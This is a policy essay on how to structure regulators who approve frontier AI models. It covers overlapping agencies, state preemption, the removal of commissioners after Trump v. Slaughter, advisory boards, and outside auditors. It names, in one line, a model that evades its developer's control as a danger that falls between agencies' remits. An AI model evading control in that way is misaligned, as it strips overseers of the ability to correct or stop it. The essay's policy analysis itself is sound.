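Shared authority also causes problems when nobody is shopping for a regulator. Two full examinations cost more than one, and in 1994 Congress encouraged bank supervisors to take turns, mainly to cut that burden. Agencies may also assume that a problem is another agency's responsibility. In 2010 two Iowa companies recalled more than half a billion eggs after a salmonella outbreak. Agriculture Department employees who graded eggs at one of them had seen unsanitary conditions there but didn't alert the FDA, which was responsible for the safety of whole eggs.

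In *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen explained that a legislature may give two agencies the same subject on purpose, because rivals have a reason to build expertise and reveal what they know. It may also leave a gap that neither agency is clearly responsible for. A law that gave cyber tests to one AI office and biological tests to another would also need to assign dangers that fit neither category, such as a model that evades its developer's control.

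Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), doubt that merging agencies is usually the answer. They prefer to make agencies coordinate through duties to consult, written agreements and joint rules, often with the president managing the process. Coordination would reduce duplicated work and might have helped in the egg case, but it would also make approvers less independent of one another and of the president. AI approvers could get much of the benefit by sharing raw test results while still deciding separately.

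### Several agencies under one president

Whether federal agencies count as separate approvers depends on who is trying to capture them. For an AI company, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and the NSA are separate targets, with different staff, budgets and congressional oversight committees. Commerce wants American companies to sell more, while the NSA worries about what adversaries could do with the product. A lobbying campaign that works on one agency may fail with another, so requiring two of them to agree should reduce wrongful approvals.

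If the president can fire the heads of all the approving agencies, requiring several approvals protects against the president little more than requiring one. The Treasury and Commerce secretaries were both involved in the events that led to the suspension of Fable 5, and there is no public sign that either slowed the other.

Agencies can still make a president's interference more visible, as CFIUS did when its members failed to agree on Nippon Steel. An official who refuses to sign also forces the president to replace him or overrule him openly. The House draft wouldn't provide even this limited safeguard. The Commerce Secretary would set up CAISI and appoint its director. The secretaries of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security would be consulted on the center's creation but wouldn't need to consent.

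Independent commissions are supposed to be further from the president's control, but since February 2025 Trump has required them to send their important rules to OIRA and follow his and the attorney general's reading of the law.

### States and the European Union

California, New York and Illinois elect their own attorneys general, whom no president can dismiss. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also regulates frontier developers. None of the three states yet requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

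The president can still pressure them. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters didn't seem to mind Fiefia's defiance. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

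The administration has also used lawsuits and funding against state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband funds. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado businesses and politicians had also wanted changes, so the federal suit may not have been decisive.

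States have biases of their own. The bank study suggests that a state supervisor goes easy on large local employers when jobs are scarce, and California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has more to lose by being strict than Illinois does. State officials may also treat a developer harshly because it is close to a president they oppose. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections left Democrats with 30 governorships and new attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. These officials are unlikely to do Trump's bidding, but they may not be neutral either.

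The European Commission is more independent of Washington than any U.S. state is. It can already order a model off the European market, and American voters and judges have no say in its decisions. But Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, so the Commission can still be pressured. It might also treat a European developer more leniently than an American one.

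States and the EU differ from a second federal approver because each controls only its own territory. A captured regulator in California could keep a good model from Californians but not from Texans, so a wrongful block does less damage than a national one would. The same limit weakens the protection against wrongful approvals, because if Texas allows a dangerous model, someone there can use it to attack a hospital in California. A strict state protects the rest of the country only if its market is valuable enough that the developer changes the model everywhere, or if its tests reveal something that other regulators then act on.

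### What federal preemption would remove

Congress can override state laws with a federal one, which is called preemption. In 2025, a budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The House discussion draft of June 2026 was narrower. It would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model," and that section would expire after three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this language could override the three state laws on frontier developers.

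The draft defines development to include the developer's decision, before release, about whether a model meets the safety thresholds for release, so a state probably could not review that decision. But states could still regulate a model's release, distribution and use. A state law that forbade companies to offer an unapproved model might therefore survive, since it regulates the offering of the model. The developer would have a strong argument that such a law in effect regulates development, and a court would have to settle the question.

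In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive outside auditors' reports on the largest developers and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If an auditor found that a developer's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell those attorneys general as well as the U.S. attorney general, so a federal official could no longer hide the finding by ignoring it.

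Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, a state can't sue a developer over a violation while the U.S. attorney general has a case against that developer for the same violation, and a state's existing suit has to stop if the attorney general files one later. A captured Justice Department could therefore block state suits against a friendly developer by bringing a weak case and drawing it out.

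The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, would block new state obligations on developers in only three areas, which are the core of the existing state laws: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also concentrate power inside the federal government. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Commerce Secretary's emergency order would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A faction would have one less way to block a model wrongfully, although officials might still use another law by giving another reason, as they did with the export order against Fable 5. But if the Secretary wrongly refused to act, no other federal official could restrict the model because of that risk.

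On November 19, Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, proposed changing its preemption clause to a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. As of December 1, her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to her rewrite of the bill.

The industry objects that a floor would leave companies with many different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The industry argues more convincingly that small companies can't afford to satisfy dozens of conflicting laws. This matters less for frontier models,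 whose developers are mostly rich and face only a few such laws. Fiefia, speaking at a December panel, was willing to let Washington handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wanted states to keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would accept federal preemption on conditions. It says Congress should first enact a regime at least as strong as the strictest measures the company proposes for catastrophic risk. Congress should then displace only state rules on the particular functions it has taken over, such as testing or the licensing of evaluators, and compliance with federal law shouldn't protect a developer from state lawsuits. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but its second condition is a useful test. The June draft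 fails this test because it would bar state laws on developing any AI model but apply its own safety duties only to frontier developers.

A federal floor would keep the states as a check on a federal approver that had become too lenient. It would do less to prevent political capture, because a state could block a model when its governor disliked the developer and defend the decision by saying that its law was more protective than the federal one. That would be true in the narrow sense that the state's law stopped more models.

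## Commissions, staggered terms and protection from removal

A president would find it harder to control a federal approver run by several people he couldn't fire. Congress has built agencies this way since 1887, and some senators have wanted the same for AI. In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent oversight body license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. Their short outline didn't give the body's size or its members' terms. A bill by Michael Bennet and Peter Welch that year called for a five-member commission to regulate digital platforms, including their use of AI.

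Congress can probably no longer make such a commission independent of the president. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for any reason. Most of a commission's other protections depend on its members being protected from removal.

### The parts of a commission

American commissions usually have five members and decide by majority vote, so an industry or a faction has to win over three people instead of one. The law usually bars either party from holding more than a bare majority of seats. The minority members lose any vote along party lines, but they see the same files as their colleagues and can publish a dissent. If an AI commission cleared models from the president's friends more readily than similar models from his critics, the minority members would be well placed to notice.

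Members serve long terms that end in different years, so a new president can't appoint the whole commission at once. The president may dismiss a member before the term ends only for stated causes. For the Federal Trade Commission, these were "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A few agencies also have income that Congress doesn't control, so a company's allies in Congress can't punish a strict regulator by cutting its budget. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has such income, along with long terms and removal protection.

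### How fast a president can fill the seats

Suppose a commission has *n* seats and terms of *T* years that end at even intervals. The average number of terms that end during a four-year presidency is then

4*n* / *T*.

| Commission | Seats | Term (years) | Terms ending in four years | Longest wait to fill a majority (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | 5 | 7 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
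| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

Three FTC terms end during about six of every seven four-year presidencies, and two end during the rest, for an average of 2.9. A one-term president can therefore usually fill a majority of the FTC's seats by the end of his term, but only two of the Federal Reserve's seven.

These figures assume that everyone serves a full term, but many members leave early. If the Federal Reserve's governors stayed seven years on average, a president would fill four of the seven seats, a majority, in a single four-year term.

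Control of the FTC was about to change much faster than the table suggests. Three of its five members were Democrats when President Trump took office in January 2025. The chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as outgoing chairs usually do, leaving two members from each party. Trump had already nominated her replacement, so he would have had a majority as soon as the Senate confirmed the nominee. Firing the two remaining Democrats gave him control at most a few months sooner, but it also removed everyone who was likely to dissent.

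### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He cited none of the three causes in the statute and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ruled for her based on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 case about the same agency and the same law. In that case, the Supreme Court unanimously decided that President Franklin Roosevelt had needed one of those causes to fire William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner.

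In 1935, the Supreme Court thought that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial and involved no executive power. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices in 2026, rejected that description. He argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it on the president's behalf. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases in its own hearings and sues companies in federal court, and the majority considered all of this executive power.

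Roberts preserved *Humphrey's Executor* only for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", and overruled whatever else remained of it. An AI approver would almost certainly fail that test. In the majority's view, an agency uses executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. An approver does this whenever it refuses a company permission to release a model.

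Roberts also doubted that the old protections had ever taken politics out of regulation. He argued that an agency insulated from the president often becomes more subservient to Congress, and that voters can't tell whom to blame for what it does.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She wrote that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 decision, and that presidents could still influence a commission by choosing its chair or shaping its budget. She also explained why a commission's other safeguards fail without removal protection. A president can get around a party limit by firing every commissioner from the other party, and can cut a seven-year term short at any time. He could even fire everyone but the chair, who would then be the sole approver.

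The FTC had only two members left, both Republicans, and Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) pointed out that nothing stops a president from leaving the other seats vacant. The party limit doesn't prevent this, because it caps each party at three seats but doesn't require empty seats to be filled.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. A business out of favor with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, he wrote, but perhaps not a series of actions by several that the president now controls. A president who wanted to punish an AI developer might therefore be able to do so through other agencies alone, without the AI approver. Gorsuch also warned that Congress can't easily take back powers it has given to such agencies, because a president can veto the attempt. Before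 creating an AI approver, Congress should therefore assume that every future president will control it.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board. In August 2025, a housing official had accused her on social media of mortgage fraud, and Trump tried to fire her a few days later. No president had fired a governor in the central bank's 111 years.

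In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts wrote for a 5–4 majority that Trump should have told Cook what the evidence was and given her a chance to respond before trying to dismiss her. Roberts didn't decide whether the accusation was true, and Trump may try again after taking those steps. The majority wanted a substantial reason for any dismissal but, as Semafor reported, declined to define exactly what would count as cause.

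Roberts based the exception on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. They had a similar independence from the president because the founders feared that even a suspicion of political meddling would damage the nation's credit. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) says the Court did not definitively settle the constitutional question.

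AI approval has no comparable history. Congress probably couldn't solve the problem by giving the job to the Federal Reserve, since Roberts wrote in a footnote that he was not endorsing new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

His practical argument still applies to AI. He wrote that without real limits on removal, any past misstep could become a pretext for firing a governor, who would know this when deciding how to vote. A commissioner voting on a model from the president's favorite company would be under the same pressure.

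### What Congress can still build

Congress can still create an AI commission with five members, seven-year terms and a limit on how many members can belong to one party. But without removal protection, a term is only a maximum, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in Cook's case, because the president can end it at any time. Although the justices didn't strike down party limits, these would do some good only under a president who chose to keep the minority members.

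Voting rules are more promising. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority, for a commission to act. Suppose an AI commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to clear a model. A developer friendly with the president must persuade at least one of the two members from the other party. If the president fires both of them, the remaining three can't clear anything until the Senate confirms a replacement.

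Requiring four of five commissioners to approve each model would protect well against favoritism, but it would also let a president halt every release by firing two of them. If the law instead cleared each model unless four commissioners voted to block it, the same two firings would let every model through. Congress would have to decide which outcome would be worse.

The commission would also need a fixed minimum number of votes to act. The FTC's own rules base its quorum on the number of members in office, so two people can run it. The National Labor Relations Board, by contrast, needs three members by law to decide cases, and it couldn't decide any for most of 2025 after Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that rules of this kind can leave an agency slow or unable to act.

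Separate funding does little to protect an agency when the president can choose who spends the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its budget from the Federal Reserve rather than Congress. In February 2025 Trump fired its director, and a week later the new acting head, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau wouldn't take its next payment.

Congress could still protect a body that only investigates and reports, because the majority in Slaughter's case left Congress free to create independent agencies to assist with its own work. The president can't dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office, for example, who has a 15-year term. A similar office could test frontier models and publish the results, but neither it nor an outside advisory board could stop a release.

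It is less clear whether Congress may protect lower-ranking officials from removal, such as the head of a testing laboratory inside a department. The Court has allowed such protection for some junior officers and didn't address the question in June. Law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was exceptionally broad, and the newspaper reported that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The administration has also moved tens of thousands of policy-related jobs into a category without the usual civil service protection. A tester who found a dangerous flaw in a favored company's model might therefore have no more job security than a commissioner.

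### Commissions in the states

The June ruling concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so states can still protect their own commissioners. California's constitution gives its Public Utilities Commission five members with staggered six-year terms. The governor appoints them, but only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote in each house and for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption.

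The governor of California appoints two of the five board members of the California Privacy Protection Agency, and the attorney general, a state Senate committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Members can be removed at will by whoever appointed them, but the governor can't remove the three chosen by others. Congress couldn't copy this arrangement for a federal approver, because the Constitution doesn't let members of Congress appoint officials who enforce the law. A state AI commission could use either model, as long as Congress hadn't preempted the state law authorizing it.

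### Whether independence reduces capture

Nobody has shown that independent commissions are captured less often than other agencies. Congress doesn't choose at random which agencies to insulate, so a simple comparison would prove little. It is also unclear which agencies should count as independent. In *Deconstructing Independent Agencies* (2013), Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz found no single feature, not even removal protection, that all the agencies commonly called independent share. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, has no removal protection in its statute, although presidents long behaved as if it did. This custom protected commissioners about as well as a law would have, but only while presidents followed it.

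Party limits do at least change who serves. In *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel used campaign contributions to estimate the politics of hundreds of appointees. They found that in recent decades, members from the party opposing the president generally did hold that party's views. Critics had suspected presidents of getting around the limits by appointing people who belonged to the other party in name only. Feinstein and Hemel didn't show that these members improved any decisions, and they studied a period when presidents rarely fired commissioners.

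Central banks provide some evidence on whether independence works. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. The comparison with AI is imperfect because inflation is easy to look up, while nobody has a reliable count of wrongful approvals. Central banks also mainly have to resist politicians who want low interest rates before an election, whereas an AI approver would have to resist AI companies as well.

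### Protected from the president but not from industry

William Humphrey's career illustrates the risk that protection from removal will shield a commissioner who favors industry. According to a historian whom Gorsuch cites, Humphrey had close connections with lumber companies in the Northwest, which had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. He called the agency he helped run an instrument of oppression. Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to his economic program, but the 1935 decision would have protected Humphrey from removal.

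The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that a commission that keeps its distance from the president loses its strongest political ally. When the public stops paying attention, the regulated industry is the main group that still cares what the commission does, and the commissioners come to depend on its goodwill. Members of Congress are a poor substitute for the president if they represent districts where the industry employs many people.

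Senior officials at California's utilities commission grew close to a company they regulated, despite the commission's constitutional protections. In 2010 a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. Emails later made public showed friendly private dealings between the company and senior commission officials, including the commission's president, Michael Peevey, who had once run another utility. The company didn't fully control the commission, which imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on it in 2015, but Peevey had left by then.

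Protection from removal may lower the risk of political capture while raising the risk of industry capture. Nobody knows the real probabilities for AI, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose protection cuts the risk of political capture from 15 to 5 percent but doubles the risk of industry capture from 5 to 10 percent. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one falls from about 19 to about 15 percent. But if the political risk starts at only 5 percent and falls to 2, and the industry risk still doubles, the overall chance rises from about 10 to about 12 percent.

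Rachel Barkow, a law professor, concluded in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that the traditional features of independence aren't enough to protect an agency from a well-organized industry. She gives more attention to an agency's funding, limits on the jobs its officials may take after they leave, and its ability to publish information that the public will notice. The June ruling leaves Congress free to use all three, but none of them would stop a president from firing an official who used them well.

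Bernstein's argument also assumes that the president will restrain the industry, but sometimes he wants what the industry wants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors before they can operate, is probably the closest American equivalent to an AI approval commission. In May 2025 Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Three weeks later he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member whose term ran until 2029, without giving a cause. The statute still required a cause, and the Supreme Court had not yet overruled the 1935 decision.

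Politicians in both parties had complained for years that nuclear licensing was too slow, so Trump's order had a legitimate purpose. There is no public evidence that Hanson was blocking a particular reactor or that his colleagues changed a decision after he left. But the remaining commissioners had seen the president dismiss one of them and had to meet his deadline, and the industry they regulated wanted faster licensing as much as he did.

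### Two kinds of regulator in Europe

The European Union requires independent regulators for personal data but not for AI models. The AI Office, which carries out most of the European Commission's work on general-purpose models, is part of a Commission department and answers to the commissioners. The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which gives the office some independence from those governments but very little from the Commission's own politics. The Commission's president can make any commissioner resign, and the office is also supposed to help Europe's AI industry grow.

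Data-protection authorities have much stronger guarantees of independence. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires independent supervision of personal data, and EU law forbids the authorities' members to take instructions from anyone. A government may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify for the job. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its commissioner's term early when it reorganized its authority. The European Parliament and national governments could give a future AI approver similar protection, and no European equivalent of the *Slaughter* ruling prevents this.

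Independence hasn't made every data-protection authority strict. Ireland's authority supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. In 2021 it planned to fine WhatsApp no more than €50 million for failing to tell users properly how it used their data. Other national authorities objected, and the board on which they all sit made the Irish authority reconsider. The final fine was €225 million. In 2025 the Irish government appointed a former lobbyist for Meta, WhatsApp's owner, as one of the authority's three commissioners. EU law protects her from dismissal as it does the other two.

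## Advisory boards and independent evaluators outside the agency

Job security can't stop an approver from leaning toward the industry, since EU law protects a commissioner who used to lobby for Meta from dismissal as firmly as it protects her colleagues. A board of outside experts might help by reviewing the same evidence as the approver and publishing its own opinion. The board can't clear or block anything, but an approver that disagrees with it has to explain why in public.

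The main drawback of requiring a second approver's agreement is that a political faction can block a good model by capturing either approver. An advisory board avoids this because it has no power to block a model, though a hostile report from it might give a captured approver an excuse to do so. The disadvantage is that an approver who doesn't mind the embarrassment can ignore the board.

The earlier example of a hidden test result shows roughly how well embarrassment can deter deals. Suppose a board that has seen the same tests publishes a warning, which raises the official's chance of exposure from 20 to 60 percent. The expected penalty then triples to $3 million, enough to deter a deal if the developer has less than $60 million at stake, compared with $20 million before. That penalty is still far too small when the developer has $200 million at stake, and it doesn't rise at all if the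 board never sees the tests.

### The reactor committee

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission was considering a permit for Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside scientists and engineers, warned that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commission issued the permit anyway and refused to publish the warning.

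Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law. The committee had to review every application to build or operate a power reactor, and its reports had to be public unless they contained classified information, but it had no veto. Fermi 1 went into operation, and in 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel partly melted. Nobody was hurt, so the accident doesn't show whether the commission should have refused the permit.

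The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is vulnerable because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which it checks, appoints its members, now to four-year terms. A captured commission could gradually fill the committee with allies. The president also has some influence. In May 2025 Trump ordered the commission to cut the committee's staff and work to the legal minimum. He could not abolish the committee because a 1957 law requires it.

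### How often the FDA overrules its advisers

The FDA consults panels of outside doctors and scientists on some of its harder decisions. It chooses the members and writes the questions, and it can skip the panel for a new kind of drug if it explains why. The panels normally meet and vote in public.

The FDA usually follows the advice of its advisory panels. Daval, Kesselheim and colleagues (2023) found that its decisions agreed with 88 percent of panel votes on drug approvals from 2010 to 2021. It approved 97 percent of the drugs that panels favored, but also a third of those they voted against. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), who studied the years 2008 to 2015, found disagreement in 22 percent of cases, and the FDA was stricter than the panel in about three quarters of these. Part of the difference between the two studies may come from drugs that the FDA first rejected and approved years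 later.

The panels' influence on the agency is easier to judge from cases in which the two disagree. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove influence, because both see much the same evidence and would often agree anyway.

### Aducanumab

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. That October, after analyzing more data, it announced that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent more slowly than patients on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. Biogen and FDA officials worked closely on the results and wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's advisers, although an FDA statistician disagreed with the favorable interpretation.

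In November 2020, the FDA asked the panel whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

The FDA approved aducanumab anyway on June 7, 2021, by a route that the panel hadn't considered. Under accelerated approval, a company only has to show an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA relied on the drug's removal of amyloid plaques from the brain, although an FDA official had told the panel that the agency wasn't using the plaques in this way. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who called the approval probably the worst in recent American history and later co-wrote the 2023 study of panel votes.

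Within weeks, the FDA narrowed the group of patients for whom it recommended the drug, and its acting head asked for an outside investigation of the agency's dealings with Biogen. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, limited coverage mainly to patients in clinical trials. That December, two House committees reported that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year, some of which the agency hadn't properly recorded. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling the drug.

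The case does not prove capture. Patient groups had also pressed for approval, and the officials may have believed in the drug. But the vote made it immediately clear to everyone that the decision needed explaining.

A questionable approval would probably be harder to contain in AI than in medicine. Medicare could still refuse to pay for a drug that the FDA had approved, but no insurer stands between a released AI model and its users. If the model's weights are public, nobody can recall it. An AI approver should therefore have to publish its response to the advisory board before the model is released.

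The board's members also need some protection from dismissal. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines. Congress might still be able to protect the board's members after *Slaughter*, because a board that only gives advice arguably exercises no executive power.

### Outside checks on the developer

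Most current AI proposals have an outside evaluator check the developer's own safety claims and give the government the results, rather than creating a board to check the approver. The evaluator can then expose both a developer that hides a danger and an official who ignores one.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an auditor every year from 2028. No other state requires such an audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own safety plan, but doesn't decide whether the plan is good enough. The company must show the auditor unredacted documents, though it may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. It can redact the report before publishing it, and the law guarantees state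 officials only the redacted version.

CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* objects that the Illinois law creates no license, registry or disciplinary board for the auditors. California has nearly the opposite problem, because it will have official auditors whom no developer has to hire. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. One of them, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to write rules for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations will report to the state each year on their methods and funding, but don't have to report what they found in any model. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

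The second California law creates a public registry and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from doing audits the law covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to stop auditors from going easy on a future employer.

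The FRONTIER Act would go further than either state. The U.S. House text of July 2026 would require large frontier developers to have a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time so the developer couldn't tone it down first. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the verifier another seven to say whether that was enough.

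Under the bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It could lose its license if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This threat matters because the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

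Anthropic's framework would let the evaluator speak more freely. The evaluator would publish its own review of the developer's risk report and say whether it disagrees with the main conclusions or considers the redactions inappropriate. It could also publish concerns about how the developer behaved during the review.

One option in the framework would give these findings a lot of weight. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding by the developer or evaluator of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. This would make it harder for a faction to block a good model, because it would usually need an unfavorable finding as well as a friendly agency. But a developer could often protect a dangerous model by capturing only the evaluator. The trade-off is the same as when either of two approvers can clear a model alone.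 The agency could reduce that risk by rejecting evaluators it considered unqualified or biased, but this would also let a faction discard favorable findings.

Under the European Union's AI Act, an official scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate but doesn't have to. The Act also doesn't require the panel to publish its alerts, so the Commission could ignore one without the public finding out.

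The arrangements differ as follows:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the public sees | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer | Summary and redacted report | No |
| California's two laws | Developer, if it wants one | Developer may pay | Information about auditors, not their findings | No |
| FRONTIER Act audit | Developer | Developer | Summary and redacted report | No |
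| FRONTIER Act verifier | Developer, from licensed bodies | Bill doesn't specify | Summary and redacted report | No, but the Secretary can after a referral |
| Anthropic's framework | Developer, with random assignment as an option | Unsettled; government or pooled funding suggested | Evaluator's own review | No, but an agency might |
| White House Accord auditor | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | No enforceable duty to publish | No |
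| EU scientific panel | Commission | Commission | Alerts need not be public | No, but the Commission can |

### When the developer pays and chooses

Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act's audit clause all forbid developers to make an auditor's fee depend on the result. This prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but the developer can still hire a different auditor next year. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for another ten years. If a harsh report adds 30 percentage points to the risk of losing the contract, it costs the auditor an expected $15 million, even though this year's fee is safe. With only five or six possible clients, the auditor would have trouble replacing a lost one.

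Credit ratings provide good evidence that this kind of pressure works. Rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, used to charge investors, but around 1970 they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's started charging corporate issuers four years before Standard & Poor's did, and Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. During those years, Moody's ratings were higher. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to about Moody's level. The increase was concentrated in bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit.

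The agencies' mistakes were most harmful in the mortgage market. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006, 83 percent were later downgraded. The fees were one reason, but the agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

A developer can also get a lenient judgment without corrupting anyone. Suppose each honest evaluator has a 30 percent chance of passing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. A developer that quietly consults three and hires the most favorable has about a 66 percent chance of finding one that would pass the model. With five, the chance is about 83 percent. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators for rigor. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluator they approached would also help, because the ones they turned down could then speak up.

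### Ball's private regulators

Dean Ball thinks a single AI licensor would concentrate too much power and would prefer several private regulators. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a government commission that would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Participation would be voluntary for developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users who misused their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

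Ball argues that a central regulator is a monopoly, and that others besides AI companies would try to influence it. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could press it to hold back products that compete with them. Private bodies would have to compete for developers' business, which would discourage needless rules. He also expects them to adopt new technology faster than a government agency could.

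Competition could also make the private bodies too lenient. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, won more business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two incumbents' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Ball answers that if the commission revokes a negligent body's license, every developer that body certified loses its legal protection, so careful developers have a reason to avoid a lax regulator.

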